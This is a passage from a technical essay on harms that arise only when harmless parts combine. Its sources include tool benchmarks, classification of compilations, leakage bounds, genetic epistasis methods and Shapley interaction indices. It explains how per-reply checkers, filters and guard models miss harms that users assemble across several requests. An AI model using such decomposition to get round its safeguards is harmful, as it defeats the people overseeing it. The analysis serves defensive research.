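Spera examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools, drawn from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench, to find out how often capabilities depend on each other jointly. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

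These are ordinary, harmless dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure shows that the kind of rule behind the theorem is common in tool use, but not how often such a rule leads to something dangerous.

The count also has some weaknesses. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a 10% sample, with substantial agreement. Spera acknowledges that the rule could still overcount or undercount, and plans to repeat the study on two more benchmarks. The paper on Datalog reports the same 42.6% but describes the data as sessions from a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the first paper's account.

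Spera also found that in 38.2% of the ToolBench tasks that had joint dependencies and whose branches finished at different times, a simple workflow planner started a step before all of its conditions held. These are planning mistakes, but the Datalog paper presents them as cases in which two safe sets combine to produce something forbidden.

### Is a part that completes a harm really harmless?

The argument assumes that a part can be harmless and still be necessary for a harm. US officials who classify information have disagreed for decades about a similar assumption, that a collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified.

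Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same rule from the preceding order and reports that the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to give it more attention. NASA's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items.

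The rule amounts to a test for interaction, because only what the separate items leave unrevealed can justify secrecy.

The classification specialist Arvin Quist takes the opposite view in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article. Quist defends the US Department of Energy's "keystone principle", under which a classified whole must have at least one classified part. If someone cuts a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one piece must stay secret, or an adversary could reassemble the picture. Quist concludes that if unclassified items do add up to a secret, someone probably misclassified the items.

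In one explicitly additive argument, Quist reasons that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does zero damage in total. This is circular. In the AND pattern, each part also does zero damage alone, but the pair scores 10. Quist avoids the problem partly by defining secrets that arise from an association between items as a separate subject. The executive order's rule is mainly about such associations, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

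Quist's more practical argument is that classifying only the compilation achieves little, because an adversary can collect the same items and compile them independently. People who classify information should therefore assume that every reader is an expert who already knows all the related unclassified information. This changes the baseline for harm scores, as the cat litter box did. Once the bleach tip is public, the ammonia tip is no longer nearly harmless. Whichever tip is released last appears to add most of the harm, so calling one of them "the harmful part" reflects the order of release as much as its content.

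Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin from the US Atomic Energy Commission that distinguishes two ways harmless-looking data can reveal a secret. Technical data may reveal one through their association with a particular programme, which is an interaction. Shipping records may each show a trivial quantity but together reveal an important total, which is accumulation. For the records, the bulletin recommends classifying enough of them that nobody can assemble a revealing number from the rest.

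That remedy can require withholding most of the information. Quist describes a hypothetical rule that leaves the location of any one missile silo unclassified but makes the full list of 500 secret, and asks how to classify a list of 23 or 499. Suppose any 100 locations are enough to cause damage. To prevent anyone from collecting 100, officials would have to classify 401 of the 500.

Courts have faced this question too. In 1978, in *Halkin v. Helms*, a federal appeals court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from "bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major US combat units. An army regulation described the ratings of single units as unclassified. The trial court ordered the release of all the ratings, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time.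 The army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early on. An appeals court sided with the army in 1982. By then the army had also changed its regulation to make each unit's rating confidential.

Moral philosophers have argued about the same issue. G. E. Moore held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes *organic unities*. His best-known example is the enjoyment of a beautiful object, which is worth far more than the unseen object plus mere consciousness. Moore thought that the parts keep their own value and the whole has some extra value of its own, which corresponds to the division into main effects and interactions. Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that the value of a part can itself change with its surroundings, which corresponds to in-context effects. Both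 descriptions can fit the same four scores.

Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticizes a common method of argument in ethics. A philosopher compares two cases that differ in one factor, such as whether someone kills or lets die, and concludes how much that factor matters in general. Kagan objects that this works only if factors contribute separately and add up. Killing may be much worse than letting die in most cases but no worse in self-defence, because self-defence changes how much the difference matters.

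In *Morality, Mortality* (1996), Frances Kamm accepts that context can change the weight of a factor, but argues that one fair comparison in which killing is worse than letting die is enough to show that the two are not morally equivalent in themselves. Similarly, a safety test in which adding a component makes a system more harmful shows that the component can matter, but a component that changes nothing in one system may still be dangerous in another.

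### Parts that make the whole safer

In Spera's framework, adding capabilities can never make an unsafe set safe, because the larger set can still reach everything the smaller one could, including whatever was forbidden. The Datalog paper proves that the framework cannot express any rule that violates this property. The cases it lists as outside the framework include revocable capabilities and capabilities whose meaning depends on context.

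This is reasonable for software tools, since an agent that can transfer money doesn't lose that ability when it gains a calendar. But with text, an addition can often reduce the harm of the whole. Suppose the two cleaning tips together score 10, and a third sentence says never to use the two products on the same floor. The score might then fall to 2 for a careful reader. Similarly, an article that quotes a false medical claim can make it less harmful by rebutting it.

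How much a warning reduces harm depends on the reader. Someone who stops reading before the warning gets no benefit from it, and someone who wants to produce the gas learns from it which products to combine. For a malicious reader, the assumption that additions never reduce harm may be roughly true.

Checking each part can also block safe text, because a safe whole, such as a warning, can contain a harmful part. A checker that blocks any text with a harmful part will block an article that quotes a false medical claim to correct it. The moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues tested made a similar error with replies to hate speech.

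Removing a part can also make a text more dangerous. A filter that deletes every sentence naming both bleach and ammonia would delete the warning and leave the two tips, raising the score from 2 back to 10. A guard model that stops an answer midway can also cut off a warning that was coming.

Some extensions of Datalog allow rules such as "harmful unless a warning is present". With such rules, finding a minimal unsafe set inside a text no longer proves that the text is unsafe, because something else in the text may cancel the harm, so the checker has to evaluate the whole text.

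### Limiting what each answer reveals

A checker might still offer some guarantee if it limited how much each answer could contribute to a harm, instead of labelling the answer safe or unsafe. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for harmful knowledge.

They consider a person who wants the answer to a forbidden question and has some initial belief about each possible answer a, written p(a). After receiving a set of replies h from the model, the person's belief becomes p(a | h). The *leakage* is

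the sum, over all forbidden answers a, of p(a | h) × log [p(a | h) / p(a)].

For example, if there are four possible answers, only the correct one is forbidden, and the person's belief in it rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. If the replies mislead the person and the belief falls to 10%, the leakage is about −0.09. So this measure, unlike Spera's closure, can fall when the person receives more text. The *expected leakage* is the average leakage over all the replies the model might give, after its defences have acted on them.

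Suppose a defence guarantees that the expected leakage from any single reply is at most ε, whatever the person asks and whichever of a specified range of initial beliefs the person has. The defence has no memory of earlier exchanges, since a user can always start a new conversation. For k replies, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

total expected leakage ≤ kε + a dependence term for each reply after the first.

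The dependence terms measure how closely each reply is related to the earlier ones, given the answer to the forbidden question. They are zero if the replies are independent given that answer, or if the answer fully determines each reply. The limits then add up, so a hundred replies with a limit of 0.01 each leak at most 1 in total. This guarantee accounts for leaks that accumulate across replies, and a provider that wants a lower total can lower ε or k.

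Harm that arises only from combining replies appears in the dependence terms. Suppose a secret digit is the last digit of x + y, where x and y are random digits from 0 to 9. One reply reveals x and another reveals y. Neither reply alone changes the person's belief about the secret, so each leaks nothing and ε can be zero. Together they raise the belief in the correct digit from 10% to 100%, a leakage of log(10), or about 2.3. Since kε is zero, all of this leakage is in the dependence term. The theorem still holds, but a defender who knows only ε and k has no guarantee. To limit the dependence terms, the defender has to consider the replies together or have some other reason to believe they are independent.

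Even the additive part of the guarantee can make a system much less useful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, describes a simple defence called *randomised response*. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage below ε, t must be ε divided by the largest expected leakage a single unprotected answer could cause, or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. If the uninformative replies have no value to honest users, the system's usefulness falls to t times its original level.

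For example, suppose one unprotected answer could leak 2, and the provider wants to keep the additive part below 0.5 over 50 answers. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.005, so the system gives a real answer to one question in 200. A provider could limit this defence to sensitive topics, but it would need a reliable way to recognise questions related to those topics, including ones that look ordinary.

The published version also gives an upper limit on usefulness that applies to every defence of this kind, however it works. An answer can be very useful to an honest person only if that person wants to know something beyond the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer makes a malicious person more confident of something permissible. A parent who asks which cleaning products to keep apart needs the same fact as a person who wants to make chloramine, so a defence that keeps it from the second person also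 keeps it from the parent.

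## How genetics detects effects that appear only in combination

Dangerous combinations are easy to check for when someone has listed them, but nobody has such a list for text. Geneticists have the same problem with diseases. They use data on which gene variants people carry and which people are ill to try to find variants that are dangerous only together.

Geneticists call interaction between genes *epistasis*, a word with two meanings. William Bateson coined it for *masking*, in which a variant of one gene hides the effect of another gene. In Labrador retrievers, for example, one gene makes the coat black or brown, but a dog with two copies of a particular variant of a second gene is yellow either way. R. A. Fisher used a similar word, "epistacy", for deviations from additivity in a statistical model of a trait. *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* (2012) attributes some of the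 confusion about epistasis to the blurring of these two ideas.

Masking happens between genes in one animal, but Fisher's measure describes a population and depends on how common each variant is. If the variant that makes Labradors yellow is rare, a model without masking still predicts nearly every coat color correctly. The detection methods in this section test for epistasis in Fisher's sense.

### Types of epistasis

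People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If a gene has a common variant A and a rarer variant a, a person's *genotype* for that gene is AA, Aa or aa. Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues (2012), in *GAMETES*, classify interactions between genes with two pairs of terms:

- An interaction is *pure* if none of the genes affects the average risk by itself, and *impure* if at least one does.
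- It is *strict* if no smaller group of the genes also interacts, and *nested* if some smaller group does. An interaction between two genes is always strict.

A gene's effect "by itself" is an average over everyone with a given genotype, whatever their other genes. This differs from a main effect measured from a baseline. Suppose two parts form an AND pattern, scoring 1 together and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither part has a main effect measured from the baseline, but outputs that contain a given part score 0.5 on average and outputs without it score 0. Geneticists would call this interaction impure, and a test of single parts could find it. A crossed pattern is pure if its four pairs are equally common, because each part then occurs in one harmful pair and one harmless pair.

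Suppose the secret digit from the earlier example is the last digit of x + y + z, where all three are random digits. This is a pure and strict interaction among three parts, because knowing any two of the digits leaves all ten answers equally likely. Such interactions are the worst case for detection, since a search finds no sign of them until it tests all three parts together.

Urbanowicz, Granizo-Mackenzie and colleagues (2014), in *A classification and characterization of two-locus, pure, strict, epistatic models*, think pure interactions are unlikely to be widespread in real biology. They note that only a couple of the 512 possible two-gene models in which every risk is 0 or 1 are pure. Geneticists use pure interactions mainly as a hard test for their methods.

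### A pure interaction between two genes

*An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* (Setsirichok, Tienboon and colleagues, 2013) uses the following interaction in its simulations. K is the share of the population with the disease, and the nine cells in the middle give the risk for each combination of genotypes. Both variants of each gene are equally common, so a quarter of people have AA, half have Aa and a quarter have aa, with the same proportions for the other gene.

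| | BB (1/4) | Bb (1/2) | bb (1/4) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA (1/4) | 0 | 0 | 4K | K |
| Aa (1/2) | 0 | 2K | 0 | K |
| aa (1/4) | 4K | 0 | 0 | K |
| Average risk | K | K | K | K |

The averages for the first gene are

AA: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 4K = K

Aa: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 2K + ¼ × 0 = K

aa: ¼ × 4K + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = K.

The average risk is also the same in every column, so a test of either gene alone compares groups with equal risk and cannot find the effect, however many people take part. But the two genes together are very informative, because all of the disease occurs in three combinations, which 37.5% of people carry.

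The averages are equal only because the variants are equally common. If B makes up 70% of the copies instead, the shares of BB, Bb and bb change to 49%, 42% and 9%. The average risk is then 0.36K for AA, 0.84K for Aa and 1.96K for aa. The first gene now appears to change the risk more than fivefold, although the risk for each combination of genotypes is the same as before. The average risk is still K for each of BB, Bb and bb.

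Setsirichok and colleagues also use a three-gene version. The risk is 16K for two of the 27 combinations, 4K for a third and 0 for the rest. Every single-gene average is again K, but averaging over any one gene gives the same pattern of risks as the two-gene table. The interaction is therefore pure but nested, and a search through pairs can find it.

### Regression and the search through pairs

The standard statistical test is a regression with a *product term*:

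risk = β₀ + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₁g₂ + noise.

Here g₁ and g₂ are the number of copies a person has of each variant, from 0 to 2. Researchers infer an interaction if β₃ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. When each part is either present (1) or absent (0), β₃ is the interaction defined earlier, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

With three genotypes per gene, a product can represent only some of the possible patterns. In the table above, the product accounts for half of the variation in risk between genotypes. But if people become ill exactly when one of the two genes, and not both, has a mixed genotype (Aa or Bb), and the variants are equally common, β₃ is zero and the test does not detect the interaction.

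Batista, Madar and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction models matter*, therefore let users replace the product with other functions, including XOR, which represents this either-but-not-both pattern. They searched about 10,000 variants in rats and about 10,000 in mice for interactions that affect body mass index. They found many more pairs with XOR than with the product, and in rats the two methods mostly found different pairs, so a search that assumes one form of interaction can easily miss the others.

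When nobody knows which variants interact, the direct approach is to test every pair. For each pair, Setsirichok and colleagues count the ill and healthy people with each of the nine genotype combinations and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two distributions differ. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n variants, so 500,000 variants make about 125 billion pairs. Setsirichok and colleagues estimate that testing them all in 6,400 people would take their program 87.2 hours. At the same speed per test, searching all triples would take more than 1,600 years.

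At the usual 5% significance level, 125 billion tests of pure noise would yield about 6 billion false "interactions". The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 4 × 10⁻¹³. For 500,000 tests of single variants it gives 10⁻⁷, so a pair needs much stronger evidence than a single variant. Batista and colleagues use a more lenient procedure that limits the expected share of reported findings that are false.

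Setsirichok and colleagues measured how much harder this correction makes it to detect interactions. They simulated a disease with two separate causes, each a pure interaction between two genes, with one cause responsible for three quarters of the cases. With 1,600 people, their method found both pairs in 95% of data sets that had 20 variants, 55% with 1,000, 30% with 10,000 and 13% with 100,000. With 6,400 people, it found both pairs in 100% of the data sets that had 100,000 variants.

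Researchers can shorten the search by keeping only variants that affect risk by themselves and then testing pairs among those. If 1,000 variants remain, they form only 499,500 pairs. Batista and colleagues show that the mathematics of these models does not justify this filter. Their rat data contained interacting pairs in which neither variant had an effect of its own. In the two-gene table, the filter would discard both genes before anyone tested them together.

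### Two other methods

*Multifactor dimensionality reduction* (MDR) does not assume a formula for the interaction. For a chosen group of genes, it works as follows:

1. Sort people by their combination of genotypes.
2. Label a combination high-risk if it contains many ill people relative to healthy ones, and low-risk otherwise.
3. Use these labels to predict who is ill among people left out of the first two steps, and record the accuracy.
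4. Repeat this for other groups of genes, and keep the group with the highest accuracy.
5. Shuffle the labels "ill" and "healthy" at random many times, to see how often chance alone does as well.

If the disease is rare and the sample has equal numbers of ill and healthy people, MDR would label three combinations in the two-gene table as high-risk. This would flag every ill person but also about 37.5% of the healthy ones, for an accuracy of about 81%. Either gene alone would give an accuracy of 50%.

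MDR can find larger groups too, but the number of groups to test grows very quickly with group size. Setsirichok and colleagues estimate that testing all groups of up to ten among 1,000 variants would take 2.75 × 10²¹ seconds, or about 87 trillion years. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the genes interact, because one gene with a strong effect of its own can produce it. *FAM-MDR* (2010) reports false-positive rates of up to 100% in simulations without any interaction when the analysis did not correct for single-gene effects.

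The *marginal epistasis test* reduces the number of tests by first checking whether a variant interacts with anything at all. Crawford, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies*, fit this model for each variant k:

trait = constant + effect of k + effects of the other variants + Σ αₗxₖxₗ + noise.

The x's are genotypes, and the sum runs over every other variant l. There are more α's than people, so the α's cannot all be estimated separately. Crawford and colleagues instead treat them as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance proportional to σ². If variant k interacts with no other variant, σ² is zero, so one test of whether σ² is zero replaces a separate test for each possible partner.

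For 500,000 variants, this means 500,000 tests instead of 125 billion. If 500 variants pass, there are only 124,750 pairs to check among them. But each test is slower because it uses everyone's data on all variants. For 10,000 variants and 5,000 people, a quick approximate version took 68 minutes and an exact one took almost 11 hours. The method also relies on products of genotypes, so it would miss the XOR pattern described above.

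### How often the methods succeed

*Evaluating the detection ability of a range of epistasis detection methods* (Russ, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve programs on 1,560 simulated data sets. Each data set had about 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people and one true interaction among up to 2,500 variants. A program succeeded if it ranked that interaction among its top 50. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in disease that the interaction explains.

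| Interaction | Best program | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pair, heritability 2% | BOOST | 100% |
| Pure pair, heritability 1% | BOOST | 71.7% |
| Pure pair, heritability 0.5% | BOOST | 18.3% |
| Impure pair, average of five patterns | epiACO | 65.5% |
| Pure triple | wtest | 21.1% |
| Impure triple | wtest | 56.7% |

BOOST quickly tests all pairs, epiACO searches with a method modelled on foraging ants, and wtest compares how genotypes are distributed among ill and healthy people. BOOST ranked the true pure pair first in 53.9% of cases. A heritability of 1% is a weak signal. It corresponds to a K of about 0.5% in the two-gene table, so even people with the riskiest genotypes stay healthy 98% of the time.

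MDR found 62.2% of the impure pairs overall. It was the best program on four of the five patterns, with success rates between 54.2% and 90.9%, but it found no pairs with the fifth, an AND pattern in which the risk rises only for people with two copies of the rarer variant of both genes. Only about 50 of the 2,000 people have that combination, and fewer than ten have the equivalent combination for three genes. Russ and colleagues suggest that random differences among the many other people obscure the effect when MDR searches for the most accurate table.

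A slower program called GSS found most of these pairs, but it needed 46 hours for 2,500 variants, while BOOST took 13 seconds. Combining programs helped little, because the best program for a given pattern usually found whatever the others found. These simulations are also small. A real study may start with 750,000 variants, and its success rates would probably be lower unless it also had many more people.

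### How much of the variation is additive

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) argue in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* that additive models usually predict traits well, which we would not expect if interactions between genes were common. They find that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it.

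Hill and colleagues draw part of their evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genetic variants, while non-identical twins share half on average. If effects are additive, the correlation in a trait should be twice as high for identical twins as for non-identical twins, and interactions should make the ratio larger. Across 86 traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins, a ratio of exactly two. A shared environment could offset the effect of interactions, but Hill and colleagues consider an exact cancellation unlikely.

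They also explain how genes can interact while the variance remains mostly additive. In one of their models, a trait has the value 2 for BBCC and bbcc, 0 for BBcc and bbCC, and 1 for every other genotype. When all variants are equally common, the variance comes entirely from the interaction. If the rarer variant of each gene makes up 40% of the copies, 14% of the variance is additive. This share rises to 43% when the rarer variants make up 30% of the copies, 69% at 20% and 88% at 10%. When c is rare, nearly everyone has CC, and among those people each copy of B adds 1 to the trait. Most variants in a population are either rare or very common, so most of the variance is additive.

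Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, accept that additive variance is usually large but deny that this shows how genes act. The standard method first attributes as much variance as possible to additive terms and leaves only the remainder to interactions. Huang and Mackay reversed this order. In data on human height, terms for interactions between randomly paired variants explained even more of the variance than additive terms did, according to their best estimates. The usual reasoning would then imply that additive effects are unimportant, which they consider just as wrong as dismissing interactions when additive variance is large.

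The two positions are compatible if one is about prediction in a population and the other is about what genes do. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) makes this distinction when it describes the common view, which is that interactions occur everywhere in the cell but few are visible in the statistics. Results also vary between data sets. Bloom et al. (2015) studied yeast and reached the conclusion in their title, *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026), also on yeast, reports that genetic differences explained 95 to 99% of the variation in ten traits, but additive effects explained only 38 to 76%.

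For harm, Hill and colleagues' result is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on the pattern of interaction. They note that the additive share is low when every combination except one is favourable, and many combined harms have this form. Suppose two parts each occur independently in a share q of outputs, and only outputs with both are harmful. The additive share of the variance is then

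2q / (1 + q).

If each part occurs in half of all outputs, the additive share of the variance is 67%. If each occurs in 1% of outputs, the additive share is only 2%, and nearly all of the variance comes from the interaction.

### The dispute over proteins

Biologists can make thousands of variants of a protein and measure each one, so they can compare combinations of amino acids that would be rare in nature. Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 such data sets in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024). Their model contains an effect for each amino acid, interactions between pairs of amino acids, and one simple curve that accounts for the limits of the measurement, a form of global epistasis. It explained a median of 96% of the variance, and more than 92% in every data set. A tiny fraction of the effects and interactions accounted for 90% of the variance. Some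 searches for interactions in language models also exploit this kind of sparsity.

Park and colleagues measure effects from the average of all variants instead of from one reference protein. They argue that earlier studies overestimated complex interactions partly because using a reference lets measurement errors build up. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, responded to an early version of the paper. They show that both kinds of model give identical predictions when fitted by ordinary regression, if each site has two possible states. They argue that Park and colleagues had only interpreted the same results differently.

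Their example is an AND pattern with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Measured from the first combination, the pattern has an interaction of 1 and no additive effects, but measured from the average, it has both. They also object to fitting a curve when the measured quantity is already an energy, which is a natural scale for adding effects. In one of their own antibody data sets, a model with interactions among up to five sites predicted best.

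In *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”* (2024), Park and colleagues reject the claim of equivalence. They maintain that interactions among more than two amino acids contribute negligibly in all 20 data sets and that the published paper already addressed the main objections.

Whoever is right, the 96% includes interactions between pairs, so it does not support a purely additive model. A model can also explain much of the variance and still predict poorly. When all four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit to the AND pattern explains 67% of the variance. It predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 where the true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so every prediction is off by 0.25. Park and colleagues themselves find that interactions among three or more amino acids strongly affect a small fraction of proteins. In a safety test, the few cases that a statistical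 model predicts badly may matter most.

### What carries over to harm

A developer looking for harmful combinations should not first discard the parts with low individual scores. In a crossed pattern whose four pairs are equally common, every part has the same average harm, so ranking the parts by average harm doesn't help find the harmful pairs. A phrase's average harm also depends on the data, so the phrase can look harmless in one collection of conversations and risky in another only because the phrases it interacts with are more common in the second.

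Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare harmful combinations. In the earlier example, 20 conversations contained both cleaning tips. If those are the only harmful ones among a million, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.998% accurate. A classifier that flags all 10,000 conversations with the bleach tip catches all 20 but is only 99.0% accurate, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the one that flags nothing.

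Geneticists reduce this problem by studying equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A safety test can likewise use equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but that may not be enough. If 10 of 1,000 harmful cases involve a particular combination, missing all 10 lowers accuracy on the 2,000 balanced cases by only half a percentage point. Evaluators therefore have to report the catch rate for each kind of combination separately.

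A method that does well on combinations should also be compared with an additive model, since an additive score can flag some of them too. A commentary on preLights, a site that discusses new biology papers, criticizes the lack of a direct comparison with a simple additive model for MULTI-evolve, a protein design method. Its developers say it learns epistasis.

The analogy with genetics is limited because text has no fixed list of parts. A genetic study has a fixed list of variants, and everyone has one of three genotypes for each. But people can word the same cleaning tip in countless ways, and most exact combinations of sentences occur only once, so researchers have to group sentences by meaning before they can count combinations.

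The genetic methods described here treat a combination of genotypes as an unordered set, but the effect of a text also depends on the order of its parts. A warning before an instruction can have a different effect from the same warning after it. Ten messages can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a method that ignores order gives all of them the same score.

The most serious difference from genetics is that people can choose harmful combinations. Inheritance shuffles genes largely at random, so a combination that is rare in one generation will usually be rare in the next. If a malicious user discovers that two harmless-looking requests work together, that pair may go from 20 occurrences one month to thousands the next. Low frequency in past data is therefore weak evidence of safety. But safety testers can also choose combinations. They can write a suspicious pair of requests and score it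 immediately, while geneticists who study people have to find someone who already carries the pair of gene variants they suspect.

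## Shapley values and interaction indices

The *Shapley value* divides a total among the parts that produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and SHAP treats each word or other input as a player. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the baseline, so the fact that they do is not evidence that harm is additive. *Interaction indices* also assign credit to pairs and larger groups of parts, so they can show interactions that Shapley values don't show.

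### How the Shapley value works

Imagine adding the parts one at a time in a random order, and noting how much each part changes the harm score when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, write this without listing the orders. For n parts, the value of part i is the sum, over all subsets S that do not contain i, of

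|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. In the cleaning example, the score is 0 with neither tip, 1 with either tip alone and 10 with both, so the bleach tip adds 1 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 5, and the ammonia tip has the same value.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list as follows:

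- *Efficiency*: the values of all parts sum to the full score minus the baseline.
- *Symmetry*: two parts that have the same effect in every context get the same value.
- *Linearity*: if a harm function is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.
- *Dummy*: a part that never changes the score gets 0.

Efficiency holds because every order begins with no parts and ends with all of them, so the changes along the way sum to the full score minus the baseline. Shapley values average each part's changes over all orders, so they have the same sum. For the cleaning tips, each order gives 1 + 9 = 10. Efficiency doesn't require the parts to contribute separately. If harm were additive, each tip's Shapley value would equal its main effect, but here the values are 5 and the main effects are 1.

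Among additive approximations that are exact for the empty set and the full set, Shapley values nevertheless give the smallest weighted squared error over all subsets (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*). The weights favour subsets with very few parts or nearly all of them. Even the best additive approximation by this measure can be poor, as it is for the cleaning tips.

### Four patterns with two parts

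The same Shapley values can describe very different harm functions:

| Pattern | Neither part | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

A moderator who sees only the Shapley values, 1/2 and 1/2, can't tell how much removing part A would reduce the harm. Removing it would halve the harm in the additive case, eliminate it in the AND case, and leave it unchanged in the OR case.

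Two edits to a sentence can produce the last pattern. Adding "never" to "keep bleach and ammonia apart" makes it dangerous, and so does changing "keep apart" to "mix", but making both edits keeps it safe. Both Shapley values are 0, the same as for two edits that have no effect.

### Möbius coefficients

The most complete description of a harm function gives every group of parts its own number. The *Möbius coefficient* of a group S, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is

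a(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

For a single part this is the main effect, and for a pair it is the two-part interaction. For three parts it is

a(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅),

which is whatever remains of the joint score after the baseline, the main effects and the pair interactions come out. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S, including the empty one, gives back v(S). A harm function is additive exactly when the coefficient of every group of two or more parts is 0.

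Möbius coefficients also separate main effects from interactions, which a Shapley value combines into one number. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes the Shapley value as dividing each interaction equally among its members. The bleach tip therefore gets 5, its main effect of 1 plus half of the interaction of 8. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a model only if none of the models under consideration has interactions. As a check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data and distrusting SHAP if the additive model is clearly less accurate.

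### Indices for groups of parts

Twenty messages have more than a million Möbius coefficients, too many for anyone to read. The coefficient of a pair also describes how the two parts interact when no other part is present, which may differ from how they interact in the actual conversation. Interaction indices address both problems. They usually stop at pairs or triples, and most of them average a group's interaction over different contexts. In a context T, the interaction of A and B is

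v(T with A and B) − v(T with A) − v(T with B) + v(T).

The four Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups, but the extended axioms no longer determine a unique rule. Researchers have therefore proposed several indices, all of which satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) note in *SHAP-IQ* that every index with these three properties is a weighted sum of in-context interactions, so the indices differ only in their weights.

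The *Shapley interaction index* of Grabisch and Roubens treats a pair of parts as a single player and averages the pair's interaction over the sets of players that precede it in a random order. It adds a recursive axiom, under which the interaction of A and B equals A's value when B is always present minus A's value when B is always absent. Single parts keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the total. Any credit for groups is added on top of that total, so the index is not efficient.

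The *Shapley-Taylor index* of Dhamdhere and colleagues restores efficiency and drops the recursive axiom. The user picks a largest group size, k. Each group smaller than k gets its Möbius coefficient, and each group of size k gets its own coefficient plus a share of the larger interactions that include it. Under the underlying axiom, *interaction distribution*, an interaction among k or more parts cannot be credited to any group smaller than k.

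*Faith-Shap* keeps efficiency but drops both of the extra axioms. Tsai and colleagues instead require the index to best approximate the harm function using groups up to the chosen size, minimizing the same kind of weighted error that produces Shapley values.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines a series of *n-Shapley values*. With n = 1 they are Shapley values, and when n equals the number of parts they are a full decomposition into main effects and interactions. For every n, the terms sum to the prediction, a property called efficiency. For n = 2, pairs keep their Grabisch-Roubens values, and half the value of every pair a part belongs to is subtracted from that part's Shapley value. This subtraction preserves efficiency but violates the recursive axiom.

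### A harm that needs three parts

Suppose a harm occurs only if three facts are all present, as in the computer tasks in *SEAM*. The score is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. By symmetry each fact has a Shapley value of 1/3. The indices describe this function as follows:

| Description | Each single part | Each pair | The triple | Sum of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
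| Grabisch-Roubens | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3½ |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| n-Shapley, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |

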